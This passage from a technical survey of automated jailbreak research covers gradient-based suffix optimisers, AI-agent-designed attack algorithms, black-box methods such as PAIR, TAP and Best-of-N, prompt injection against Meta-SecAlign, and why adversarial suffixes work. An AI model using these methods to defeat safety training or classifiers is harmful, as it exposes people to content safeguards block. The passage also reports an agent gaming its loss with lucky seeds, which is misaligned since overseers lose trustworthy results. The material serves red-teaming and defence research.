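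I-GCG's advantage also disappeared in a harder test. In *Breadth Beats Depth* (September 2026), Xiao, Wei and colleagues optimised one suffix on 20 HarmBench requests and tried it on 200. On Llama 2 7B, I-GCG succeeded on 29.8% and ordinary GCG on 43.7%.

Their own method, BOSS, keeps GCG's steps unchanged but divides the budget differently. It runs ten searches of 30 steps instead of one of 500, then continues the four most promising suffixes for 50 more steps each. The total is still 500 steps, but one bad early choice no longer decides the result. BOSS raised GCG's success rate from 43.7% to 78.7%.

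BOSS also changes how suffixes are selected. In addition to the average loss across requests, it considers how many requests have a loss below a threshold and the average loss on the hardest ones, because the overall average can favour a suffix that makes no progress on requests that still fail. Suppose three requests already work, with a loss of 0.5 each, and a fourth fails with a loss of 3.0. A suffix that cuts only the first three losses, to 0.1 each, has an average loss of 0.825. One that cuts only the fourth, to 2.0, has an average of 0.875. GCG would choose the first suffix, although only the second makes progress on the request that fails.

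Xiao and colleagues had a success rate of 55.0% when they used these criteria only to decide which searches to continue, and 65.2% when they used them only to choose the final suffix. This fits Liao and Sun's earlier finding that the lowest loss is a poor guide to which finished suffix will work.

### Letting a small model do the first tests

Each GCG step runs the target model on 512 candidates, most of which turn out to be useless. Probe sampling, by Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, gives most of this work to a much smaller "draft" model such as GPT-2. The draft model computes a loss for every candidate, while the target model does so for a small random sample. The algorithm compares the two rankings of the sample to get an agreement score α between 0 and 1. It then passes the draft model's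 favourites to the target model, and the number it passes on is

(1 − α) · B / R

where B is the batch size and R is a fixed reduction factor. With B = 512, R = 8 and α = 0.75, the target model tests 16 favourites as well as the sample. If the models agree less, it tests more.

GPT-2 works as a draft model even though it has no safety training and is far weaker than Llama 2. It only has to rank suffixes that differ from the current one by a single token, and the algorithm checks again at every step how well the two models agree. On Llama 2 7B, the time per step fell from 9.2 seconds to 2.6, and the success rate rose from 69% to 81%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the added randomness helps the search avoid getting stuck. With Flan-T5 as the draft model, the success rate fell to 57%.

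The speed gain looks more reliable than the gain in success. *Exploiting the Index Gradients* reports steps 2.6 times faster, but an increase in success rate only from 54% to 60%. Jia and colleagues list a smaller increase, from 54% to 56%. Zhao and colleagues also judged replies by checking them against a list of refusal phrases, which tends to inflate success rates.

### Searching between tokens

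Another group of methods temporarily searches over freely adjustable vectors instead of real tokens. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) gives an idea of how much easier this is, using the harmless task of finding a suffix that makes a model reply in German. With 20 such vectors in place of the 20 suffix tokens, Gemma 2 2B replied in German to 29 of 30 prompts and Qwen3-1.7B to 28. The paper concludes that having to search over real tokens limits its ordinary suffixes.

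The usual relaxation represents each suffix position as a mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A real token is a mixture with all its weight on that token. Projected gradient descent (PGD) adjusts the weights by ordinary gradient steps and, after each step, corrects any mixture that is no longer valid. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) describes Soft-GCG, a similar method built for speed, in which random sampling gradually pushes each mixture towards a single token.

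The difficulty comes at the end, when the attacker has to turn the mixtures back into tokens. If a position is 30% "red", 25% "blue" and 45% many other tokens, rounding it to "red" discards most of what the optimiser found, and the loss jumps. ADC, by Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, avoids a sudden jump by gradually limiting how many tokens each mixture may contain. The limit is

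S = exp(number of target tokens the model still gets wrong)

With ten wrong tokens, S is about 22,000, which is barely a limit. With three it is about 20, and with none it is 1, so every position must hold a real token. When S falls between whole numbers, some positions get the higher limit and some the lower. On Llama 2 7B, the adaptive limit gave a success rate of 96.2%, compared with 62.3% for a fixed limit of two tokens per position and 0% for a fixed limit of three. Momentum was just as important, since the success rate without it was 4%.

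Hu and colleagues measured 53.8% for GCG on the same 520 requests, with slightly more computation. Some of ADC's lead may come from extra tries, because it runs 16 searches in parallel, checks a rounded suffix from each at every step and stops at the first success. Matching AdvBench's exact strings is a stricter test, because it doesn't rely on a judge that might accept near misses. ADC clearly beat GCG on this test on Vicuna and Zephyr but lost on Llama 2, with 32.6% against 41.3%. A version of ADC that switches to GCG for the last 100 steps reached 75.4% with two-thirds of GCG's computation. The relaxed search seems good at finding a promising region, and GCG seems good at finding an exact solution within it.

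### Where the tokens sit

All these methods normally put their tokens after the request. Eddoubi and colleagues found that optimising the tokens as a prefix instead helped on Qwen2.5 and hurt on Mistral. Suffixes did better on four of the five models they tested, though sometimes by very little.

They also moved finished token strings to the other end of the request without optimising them again. On Vicuna, strings optimised as prefixes succeeded on 83% of requests when used as prefixes, and on 99% when success as either a prefix or a suffix counted. The attack has two tries per request under the second measure, so some of the increase would be likely even if position made no difference. *SlotGCG* (2026) uses probe tokens to find the most vulnerable gaps in the request, then spreads the adversarial tokens across them.

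### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

The gains above are hard to compare because the papers use different judges, requests and budgets. Even for GCG itself on Llama 2 7B, with a separate search for each request, the reported success rate ranges from 34.5% to 69%. *Claudini* (March 2026, later revised) put 33 existing methods through the same test, then used AI coding agents to try to design a better one.

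The agent was usually Claude Opus 4.6. It read the code and scores of the existing methods, wrote a new optimiser, ran it under a fixed limit on computation, studied the result and started again. The agent wrote programs that search for attack prompts rather than writing the prompts itself. The researchers stepped in only if it got stuck or began to cheat.

In the main experiment, the target was ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and the prompt contained only a 15-token suffix. A random target has no meaning or pattern to exploit and nothing to trigger a refusal, so the final loss depends mostly on how well the algorithm searches. With an ordinary target such as "Sure, here is a poem", an optimiser can also benefit from word patterns the model has learned, or from a trick that weakens refusals. The score doesn't rely on a judge, so a judge's errors can't distort it.

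The researchers also removed parts of the older methods that apply only to jailbreaks, such as TAO's penalty for refusals and the extra weight PGD gives to the first target token, so a method that scores badly here can still be a good jailbreak attack.

An agent that writes code can improve a method by finding better settings alone. To check for this, the researchers tuned 25 of the older methods with Optuna, a Bayesian optimisation program that uses the results of earlier trials to choose new settings. Each method got 100 trials on Qwen2.5 7B. By its sixth version, the agent had beaten the best result from all these trials, and version 82 had a loss ten times lower.

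The table gives the mean loss on new random targets. The last column is the average over five models, two of which the agent had never worked on. *Claudini* uses the name "I-GCG" for the altered-gradient method of Li, Guo and colleagues. Jia and colleagues also have a method called I-GCG, and *Claudini* tests only its multi-token updates.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|
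| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.47 |
| PGD | 7.12 | 3.54 | 4.44 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| Probe sampling | 6.68 | 4.12 | 4.10 |
| Multi-token updates | 6.58 | 3.56 | 3.88 |
| MAC | 6.18 | 3.42 | 3.85 |
| Altered gradients | 4.04 | 3.69 | 3.43 |
| TAO | 5.16 | 3.84 | 3.26 |
| GCG, tuned by Optuna | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.26 |
| Altered gradients, tuned by Optuna | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.51 |
| Agent's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 1.85 |

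Tuning alone brought GCG level with TAO and ahead of every other untuned method in the table. When a paper compares a new, carefully tuned method with GCG's default settings, any improvement may therefore come as much from the tuning as from the new idea. The agent's advantage varied greatly between models. On Llama 2 7B, version 82 did slightly worse than ordinary GCG and much worse than tuned GCG, even though Llama 2 was one of the three models the agent had worked on.

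The agents mostly combined existing parts. Version 82 joins ADC to a milder form of the altered gradients and adds up the losses of its parallel searches instead of averaging them. A different agent model, Kimi K2.6, independently reached nearly the same combination and almost the same loss on new targets (0.24 against 0.26). The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape a stalled search, such as changing a few tokens at random and continuing from there. The researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm, but they regard the results as a lower bound on what agents can do, partly because their setup made the agent run a complete attack to test each idea.

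The agents did much better with access to earlier work. The researchers repeated the experiment with agents that started from GCG alone but could still use the internet. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best training loss of 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library. GPT-5.5 reached 6.03, compared with 1.06 with the library. Without the library, Opus found probe sampling online and downloaded a small model to use with it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

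The new algorithms also worked on prompt injection, a practical task that the agents had not trained for. In a prompt injection, text placed in a document or web page is meant to override the user's instructions. The target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to ignore such text. In each of 50 test cases, the attacker had to make the model output "Hacked" instead of doing what the user asked. The best agent-designed methods succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best tuned older method.

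Checking for one fixed word doesn't require a judge, so this is stronger evidence than most jailbreak results. However, the researchers fed the optimised tokens straight to the model and did not check whether ordinary text could reproduce them, so some of the successful suffixes may be impossible to type. In a separate experiment on an open safeguard classifier, the best agent-designed method succeeded on 80% of new harmful requests, compared with 48% for the best older method.

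### What a lower loss can hide

An optimiser, or an agent that designs one, can lower the loss without becoming better at attacking. Because the suffix was longer than the random target, GPT-5.5 could start the search from a suffix that already contained the target. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets, the lowest of any agent-designed method. Against Meta-SecAlign, however, the same method did worse than the best tuned older method. In another case, after Claude ran out of real improvements, it searched for lucky random seeds and started each run from the previous run's best suffix. The training loss fell sharply, but the gain did not carry over to new requests.

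A low loss on one request can also be misleading when nobody is cheating. In the classifier experiment, the researchers optimised on a single request and tested on 40 others:

| Method | Loss on the training request | Loss on new requests | Success on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| Altered gradients | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Agent's method, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
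| Agent's method, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

The three older methods had by far the lowest training losses and the worst results on new requests.

Stronger optimisers can also still force the target opening without getting a useful answer after it. Using both of their gradient changes, Li, Guo and colleagues made Llama 2 7B produce the exact target opening for 87% of requests, but the HarmBench classifier classified only 68% of the replies as harmful answers. For at least 19% of requests, then, the attack forced the opening but did not get a harmful answer.

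## Generating jailbreak prompts without gradients

GCG and most of its successors need white-box access to compute gradients, which people who use a commercial model over the internet don't have. Some services return log probabilities with the reply, which show how likely the model was to write something else, and others return only text. Attacks exist for both cases. Some still search for a suffix, a few tokens at a time. Others recombine whole prompts, have a second language model write them, or try many variations until one works.

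### Searching with output probabilities

GCG uses gradients only to shortlist token swaps, so a simpler search can guess the swaps at random. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) add 25 tokens after the request, then repeatedly replace a few neighbouring tokens at a random position. They keep a change if it raises the log probability that the reply begins with "Sure". A search can run for 10,000 steps and restart ten times, though one run is usually enough.

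A model can still refuse after "Sure", so the team placed the request and the suffix in a hand-written template that tells the model how to begin its answer. They tuned the template on GPT-3.5 Turbo and wrote different versions for some other models. For hard requests, they started the search from a suffix that had worked on an easier one, as I-GCG does.

This combination succeeded on all 50 AdvBench requests against three sizes of Llama 2, GPT-4o and R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. GPT-4 judged the responses, and only its top score of 10 counted as a success. The 100% success rate reflects the template as well as random search, since the template without any suffix also scored 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Claude models did not return log probabilities, so they required other methods. On Claude 2.1, a manual check found that the judge had counted several failed attacks as successes. Because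 no single method worked on every model, Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that an attack must be adaptive, meaning designed with the particular model and its defences in mind.

Attacks of this kind also depend on what a service reveals. Two earlier attacks relied on an OpenAI setting that let users shift the odds of chosen tokens and see the effect in the log probabilities. Both stopped working after OpenAI changed the setting.

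*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha et al., 2024) introduces BEAST, which uses beam search to build the suffix from left to right instead of editing a finished one. At each step, BEAST extends each of k partial suffixes with k possible next tokens, sampled from the target model's predictions. It then scores the resulting candidates (100 when k = 10) by how likely each makes the target opening, and keeps the best k for the next step.

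The suffix reads more like prose than a GCG suffix because each token was a plausible continuation according to the model's own predictions. A larger k gives the search more tokens to choose from, including less likely ones, so the attack becomes stronger but slower, and the suffix less readable. On Vicuna-7B, BEAST succeeded on 66% of requests in 10 seconds each, 89% in a minute and 98% in 2.65 minutes, while the best competing method reached 46% in a minute. Sadasivan and colleagues sampled five replies per prompt and checked them against a list of refusal phrases, so all these figures are probably too high. BEAST also needs the model's predictions for text inside the user's own message, which chat services do not normally provide.

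### Evolving whole prompts

*AutoDAN* (2023) uses a genetic algorithm that starts with variations on jailbreaks written by people. The algorithm scores each prompt by how likely the model is to begin its reply with the target opening. It keeps the best prompts, then mixes and alters them to produce the next generation, so a new prompt can combine the good beginning of one with the good ending of another. The algorithm is hierarchical, in that it exchanges sentences between prompts and also changes words within sentences. It produces fairly readable text to accompany the original request.

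A genetic algorithm needs some prompts to score better than others. If they all fail about equally badly, selection has almost nothing to act on. *AutoDAN* performs poorly on Llama 2 with a protective system prompt, a weakness its own paper compares to a vanishing gradient. Basani and Zhang (2024), in *GASP*, tested AutoDAN on Llama 2 7B with their own requests and found a success rate of at most 1% with each of three judges. With one of those judges, AutoDAN reached 35% on AdvBench and 22% on HarmBench, so its success depends heavily on the requests.

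Researchers disagree about how much access the method needs. Sadasivan and colleagues call it black-box, while Basani and Zhang do not. The method uses no gradients, but its score is the probability of an opening that the model may never write. A service that returns only text doesn't provide that probability.

### A language model as the attacker

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, needs only text. An attacker model receives the aim, a description of its task and a few examples. The loop then has four steps:

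1. The attacker model writes a prompt, along with a short assessment of how to improve on the previous one.
2. The target model replies, without seeing any earlier attempt.
3. A judge scores the reply as 1 for success or 0 for failure.
4. After a failure, the prompt, reply and score go back to the attacker model, which tries again.

Suppose the target has instructions to write only in lower case, and the aim is to make it write "Paris" with a capital P. The attacker model first asks for the capital of France, properly spelled. The target answers "paris", and the judge, a program that looks for the exact word, returns 0. The attacker model concludes from the reply that the target treats spelling as a matter of style, which the rule covers. It next asks which letters of the city's name are capitals on a map. The target explains that the first one is, but still writes "paris", so the score is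 0 again. The third prompt asks for a line of code that looks up the city in a case-sensitive database. The code would fail with a lower-case name, so the target writes "Paris" and the loop stops. Both failures scored 0, so the attacker model got all its useful information from the wording of the replies.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 such conversations in parallel for each request, with at most three rounds each, so the budget was 90 queries per request. The "twenty" in the title refers to the number of queries a successful jailbreak often took. Their average query counts leave out requests on which PAIR failed. The last column below includes them, assuming each failed request used all 90 queries.

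| Target model | Success rate | Queries per success | Queries per success, with failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 | 2,216 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 2,924 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | – |

Most of PAIR's successes came in the first or second round, so refinement contributes less than the method's name implies. In conversations of more than 50 rounds, the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. The choice of strategy mattered more. PAIR gives the attacker model one of three strategies (role play, logical argument or appeal to authority), and role play alone produced 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna. A more capable attacker model did not always do better. Against Vicuna, Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests, Vicuna on 78%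 and GPT-3.5 on 69%. Chao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's safety training got in the way, and that it was harder to make the model follow the required format.

The judge decides when the search stops, so its mistakes matter more here than in a single test. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, because it wrongly passed only 7% of failed replies when compared with three human experts, although it missed 47% of real successes. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly pass at least one of 90 failed replies 99.9% of the time. PAIR's 0% success rate on Claude 2.1 suggests that the judge almost never passes plain refusals. It may more often pass replies that partly comply.

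*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis et al., 2023) extends PAIR with a method called TAP, which explores several revisions at once. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every surviving prompt. An evaluator model removes those that have strayed from the original request, and the rest go to the target. The evaluator then scores the replies from 1 to 10. If none gets a 10, the ten prompts with the highest-scoring replies go into the next round, for up to ten rounds.

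On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 44% with an average of 47.1. Without branching, TAP's success rate fell to 48%, even with 40 fresh starts per request. Removing the check for off-topic prompts lowered the success rate from 84% to 72% and raised the average number of queries to 55.4. Mehrotra and colleagues explain that without this check, off-topic prompts can fill all ten places and push out the useful ones.

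TAP needed more queries on Claude 3 Opus, averaging 116 for a 60% success rate. On Llama 2 7B, it succeeded only 4% of the time. In the same comparison, GCG's success rate on Llama 2 was 54%. A likely reason is that refusals give a text-only attack little information. If a prompt raises the chance of compliance from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the token-forcing loss falls sharply, but the attacker model will almost certainly receive another refusal.

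### Trying many times

An attacker can also generate prompts without using feedback from failed attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) makes many random variations of a request, for example by changing the capitalisation of written text or the sound of a spoken question. It sends each variation once and stops when the judge accepts a reply. It doesn't need the model's output probabilities.

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

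1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in 10 attempts, 63.4% in 100 and 99.3% in 500. A model that refuses 99 times out of 100 therefore offers little protection against someone who can try 500 times at no cost.

In practice, p differs from one request to another. Suppose that half the requests have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half can never succeed. The average is still 1%, but the success rate levels off at 50%:

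| Attempts per request | Every request at 1% | Half at 2%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 50.0% |

The same effect appears in real results. *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on Vicuna-7B that succeeded 12.55% of the time with one attempt. If every request had that same chance of success on each attempt, the success rate after ten attempts would be 74%, but the measured rate was 53%.

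How the success rate grows with N therefore depends on how p varies across requests. For any one request, the chance that all N attempts fail shrinks exponentially with N. Averaged over many requests, it shrinks more slowly, because the requests that haven't yet succeeded are increasingly the hard ones. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reported that the success rate follows a power law in N, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the power law is clean. Later researchers had also seen the curve turn exponential at large N. *Escaping Alignment* finds that the small number of requests in the datasets could be enough to explain this, because once only the hardest request is left, the curve follows that request's exponential.

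The data also make p hard to estimate. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) notes that the Best-of-N experiments stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts, so calling the attempts independent was not fully correct. If a request first succeeds on its fourth attempt, its observed success rate is one in four, which is an unreliable estimate of its true rate.

A variation may also succeed more because of luck than because of its content. In tests with spoken requests, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* applied the first 480 variations from its searches to every request, and none worked on more than five requests. A successful variation often failed even on its original request when the team sampled another reply, and for many of these prompts the most likely reply was harmless. Because the attack exploits the randomness of sampling, a single success is poor evidence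 that the same prompt will work again.

LIAR, the method of Beetham and colleagues, also relies on repetition but produces fluent prompts. GPT-2, which has no safety training, continues the request with up to 30 tokens. The attack sends many such continuations to the target and keeps the best one. It needs only text from the target and no training. Beetham and colleagues prove a bound on how far this falls short of an optimal prompt writer:

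gap ≤ KL(ρ*, ρ₀) / (N − 1)

Here ρ* is the optimal writer's distribution over suffixes, ρ₀ is GPT-2's, and KL measures how different they are. The gap is a difference in average reward, where a higher reward means a lower token-forcing loss. Doubling N roughly halves the bound. But if GPT-2 would almost never write the best suffixes, KL is large and the bound is too loose to be useful until N is also very large. With 100 attempts, LIAR succeeded on 96% of requests against Llama 3.3 70B and 37% against GPT-4.1.

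### Training a model to write the prompts

All the methods above start over for each new request. A trained generator does most of its computation once, during training, and can then write a prompt for any new request in a fraction of a second.

GASP, by Basani and Zhang, trains a generator to write suffixes, starting with examples that an uncensored model wrote for 519 harmful requests. The generator then writes a set of suffixes for a request, and GASP represents each as a vector so that similar suffixes lie close together. To limit the number of queries to the target, GASP uses Bayesian optimisation to choose which suffixes to test. A statistical model predicts the scores of untested suffixes from those of tested ones, and the search favours suffixes whose predicted score is high or very uncertain. Further training then teaches the generator to prefer the suffixes that scored well.

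The score comes from a judge model that answers 21 questions about each reply. GASP's results depend heavily on whether the same judge also does the final evaluation. With ten attempts per request on Llama 3 8B, the success rate was 71% according to GASP's own judge, 34% according to StrongREJECT and 1% according to a list of refusal phrases. Such lists usually give the highest success rate, so the replies may have contained warnings that matched the list. An independent judge is more reliable, because a generator trained on one judge's scores can learn to elicit replies that the judge scores highly.

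Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train an "investigator" model to take a desired reply and write a prompt that produces it. In the first of three training stages, they send real user prompts to the target model, collect its replies, and use supervised learning to teach the investigator to guess each prompt from its reply. After this stage, the investigator writes prompts on the right subject, but they often fail to produce the exact reply.

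The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other. The investigator generates several prompts for each reply, and the better prompt in a pair is the one that makes the target more likely to give that reply. This works, but the investigator tends to settle on one strategy. For example, it learned to get the phrase "most inexhaustible source of magic" by instructing the target to repeat it.

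The third stage, based on the Frank-Wolfe optimisation method, trains a series of new investigators and penalises each for prompts its predecessors would have written. The reward for a prompt x and a desired reply y is

log p(y | x) − λ · log q(x | y)

where p is the target model, q is the mixture of earlier investigators and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Once telling the target to repeat the phrase costs too much, the investigator has to find something else. One later prompt was the start of a famous quotation by J. K. Rowling, which the target completed with the phrase.

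The investigator with DPO alone succeeded on 100% of 50 AdvBench behaviours against Llama 3.1 8B, using the best of 25 prompts for each. The full Frank-Wolfe version scored 98% with much more varied prompts, and supervised learning alone scored 42%. A GPT-4 grader judged success, and the team says it produces some false positives. The DPO investigator also scored 98.8% at eliciting AdvBench's exact strings, which needs no judge, though this is less impressive if the target was only repeating what it was told to say.

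The first stage used WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that may include human-written jailbreaks. To test whether the investigator depended on these jailbreaks, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the training with synthetic conversations, and the investigator again succeeded on 100% of behaviours against Llama 3.1 8B. Investigators with only a billion parameters also learned to jailbreak that model.

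Investigators can look for other failures, including ones that ordinary questions might cause. In one test, an investigator tried to make the target support the myth that the colour red angers bulls. It asked which sights and sounds matadors use to provoke the bull, a question a curious user could easily have typed. The target replied that the cape's movement and colour stimulate the animal's instinct to attack.

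### Cost and readability

The methods differ in what they need from the target, how much work they do and what they do to the original request:

| Method | Needs from the target | Effort per request | Prompt | Original request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Log probabilities | Up to 10,000 steps per run | Template and unreadable suffix | Kept |
| BEAST | Token probabilities | About a minute | Partly readable suffix | Kept |
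| AutoDAN | Token probabilities | About 14 minutes | Fairly readable | Kept |
| PAIR | Text | Up to 90 queries | Fluent | Rewritten |
| TAP | Text | 12 to 116 queries on average | Fluent | Rewritten, with a check |
| Best-of-N | Text | Up to 10,000 queries | Distorted | Kept, but distorted |
| LIAR | Text | Up to 100 queries | Fluent | Kept, but extended |
| GASP | Text | 1 to 10 queries after training | Fluent | Kept, but extended |
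| Investigators | Token probabilities | 25 prompts after training | Fluent | Rewritten |

Query counts can exaggerate differences in speed between methods. In the comparison by Chao and colleagues, GCG used 256,000 queries per request on Vicuna and PAIR used 10 per success, or 25,600 times fewer. But a GCG query is a single forward pass, while a PAIR query makes the target write 150 tokens and also involves the attacker model and the judge. GCG took 1.8 hours and PAIR took 34 seconds, so GCG took about 190 times as long. PAIR also needed no graphics processor of its own and cost less than three cents per request.

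Fast generators make up for weaker prompts with more attempts. Beetham and colleagues averaged results over six open models and judged the replies by checking them against a list of refusal phrases. AdvPrompter, the other generator in their comparison, is a model trained to write suffixes. The reported times exclude the time the target model takes to reply.

| Method | Time per prompt | Success with 1 prompt | Success with 100 prompts | Perplexity |
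|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 15 minutes | 86% | – | 94,619 |
| AutoDAN | 14 minutes | 81% | – | 117 |
| AdvPrompter | 0.13 seconds, after 22 hours of training | 46% | 87% | 29 |
| LIAR | 0.08 seconds | 33% | 79% | 2 |

An attacker with unlimited queries would probably prefer LIAR to GCG, but one whose account is suspended after a few refusals might not. Generators trained on human jailbreaks also keep their advantage in fluency. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) applied 912 strategies from existing jailbreaks to 125 requests and trained generators on the best of the resulting 114,000 prompts. Prompts from the trained generators had perplexities of 24 to 39, compared with 40 to 140 for AutoDAN and for AmpleGCG, a generator trained on GCG suffixes.

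### When the request changes

An attack that rewrites a request can succeed by asking for something milder, which Beetham and colleagues call "prompt-drift". In the lower-case example, the aim was to make the target write "Paris". If the judge had accepted any capital letter, the attacker model could have asked for the chemical formula of table salt, and the reply "NaCl" would have counted as a success.

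In a similar case, an investigator had to get the target to claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The prompt was a dramatic first-person account by someone who had just been bitten, and the target continued the story with details about an enzyme in vampire saliva. The reply supports the false claim, but most readers would take it as fiction. Some of the investigators' jailbreak prompts also ask for less than the original request. Two of the later prompts asked for a single line or sentence when the original request was for a whole tutorial.

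Adding a suffix can change the meaning of a request even when the original words are kept. For example, adding "is what my sister wanted, but tell me a joke" to a request for a poem about autumn turns it into a request for a joke. Beetham and colleagues warn that longer suffixes make this more likely and that checking for refusal phrases can't detect it. They left PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N out of their comparison because those methods may change the meaning of the request.

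TAP checks for drift before it sends a prompt. For a request about cutting down a stop sign, its evaluator should accept a prompt about how a criminal would do it and reject one about repairing a fallen sign. Hossain and colleagues use a numerical score instead. It combines S, the similarity in meaning between the original request and the new prompt, with H, the probability that the new prompt is harmful. The core of the score is

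2S(1 − H) / (S + 1 − H)

which is high when the prompt stays close to the request but looks innocent. Two further factors penalise prompts that barely differ from the request and prompts that have become harmless. The score is highest at a similarity of about 0.57 and a harmfulness of about 0.43. However, it never considers the target's reply, and similarity of this kind may reflect the subject more than the question. Prompts about felling a stop sign and repairing one have most of their words in common.

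The more direct test compares the reply with the original request and ignores the prompt that produced it. TAP's judge does this, whereas PAIR's judge reads the rewritten prompt together with the reply. Under TAP's approach, good instructions for repairing a sign would count as a failed jailbreak, even if the target gave them willingly.

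## Why adversarial suffixes work and when they transfer to other models

A search algorithm can find a suffix that works without revealing why it works, so researchers have examined the internals of open models while a suffix takes effect. Their explanations also matter for transfer, because a suffix should work on a second model only if it exploits something the two models share.

### How a suffix takes over the start of the reply

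In the models these attacks target, only attention moves information between token positions, so a suffix must influence the reply through attention, either directly or through the tokens in between. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced this influence in Gemma 2 2B. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes, each for a single AdvBench request, and combined them with 741 harmful requests to get almost 900,000 prompts.

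The suffixes worked mainly through a short route, from the suffix to the template tokens that open the assistant's turn. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens in 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all of the attacks failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text stopped the attack only occasionally. They also ran the reverse test on 300 pairs of prompts, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request. Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed.

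The suffix does more than make the model start with "Sure" and continue from there. When the researchers supplied the affirmative opening themselves and blocked the same route again, more than 60% of the attacks still failed for most suffixes.

To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated how much of the signal reaching the last token before the reply comes from the suffix:

dominance = (s · t) / (t · t)

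Here t is the total attention output at that token in one layer, and s is the part from the suffix. If t is (4, 2) and s is (3, 2), the dominance is 16/20, or 0.8, leaving 0.2 for everything else in the prompt. GCG suffixes scored at least 1.5 times as high as other added text, including hand-written jailbreaks and instructions about formatting. In some layers, the harmful request contributed almost nothing. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this effect hijacking.

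Suffixes that hijacked the model more strongly tended to be more universal, meaning that they worked on more requests. Although the team optimised each suffix for only one request, most worked on more than 2% of the 741 requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance in layer 20 and the share of requests broken was 0.55. This moderate correlation leaves about 70% of the variation in the rankings unexplained. The relationship also held among attacks that ended in refusal, so it doesn't merely reflect what happens inside the model after an attack succeeds.

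Two interventions provide stronger evidence than the correlation. One changed GCG's objective to reward attention from the suffix to the template tokens. The other kept the suffixes unchanged and reduced the strongest 1% of the signals from the user's message to those tokens to a tenth of their size.

| Model | Requests broken per suffix, ordinary GCG | With attention rewarded | Attack success, unchanged model | With strongest signals weakened |
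|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 60.0% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 60.0% | 16.3% |

The starting rate of 60% is presumably the same for every model because of how the team chose the test prompts. Weakening the signals lowered scores on two tests of general ability by at most 2.2 points. Rewarding attention helped much less on Qwen2.5, where ordinary suffixes were already fairly universal.

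### Moving the model away from refusal

Dominance measures how much of the signal comes from the suffix, but not what the signal does. Another line of research looks at its direction. At each token and layer, a model holds a long list of numbers called an activation. The refusal direction is the difference between two averages:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

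In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that removing this direction from the activations of open chat models stopped them from refusing. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, such as one for the benefits of yoga.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested whether a suffix works by moving the activation against this direction. They made 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 suffixes per model, and tried each one on the other 99 requests. They defined a suffix's push as

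push = a · r − a′ · r

where a is the activation for the request alone and a′ is the activation with the suffix added. If the request alone scores 8 along the refusal direction and 3 with the suffix, the push is 5.

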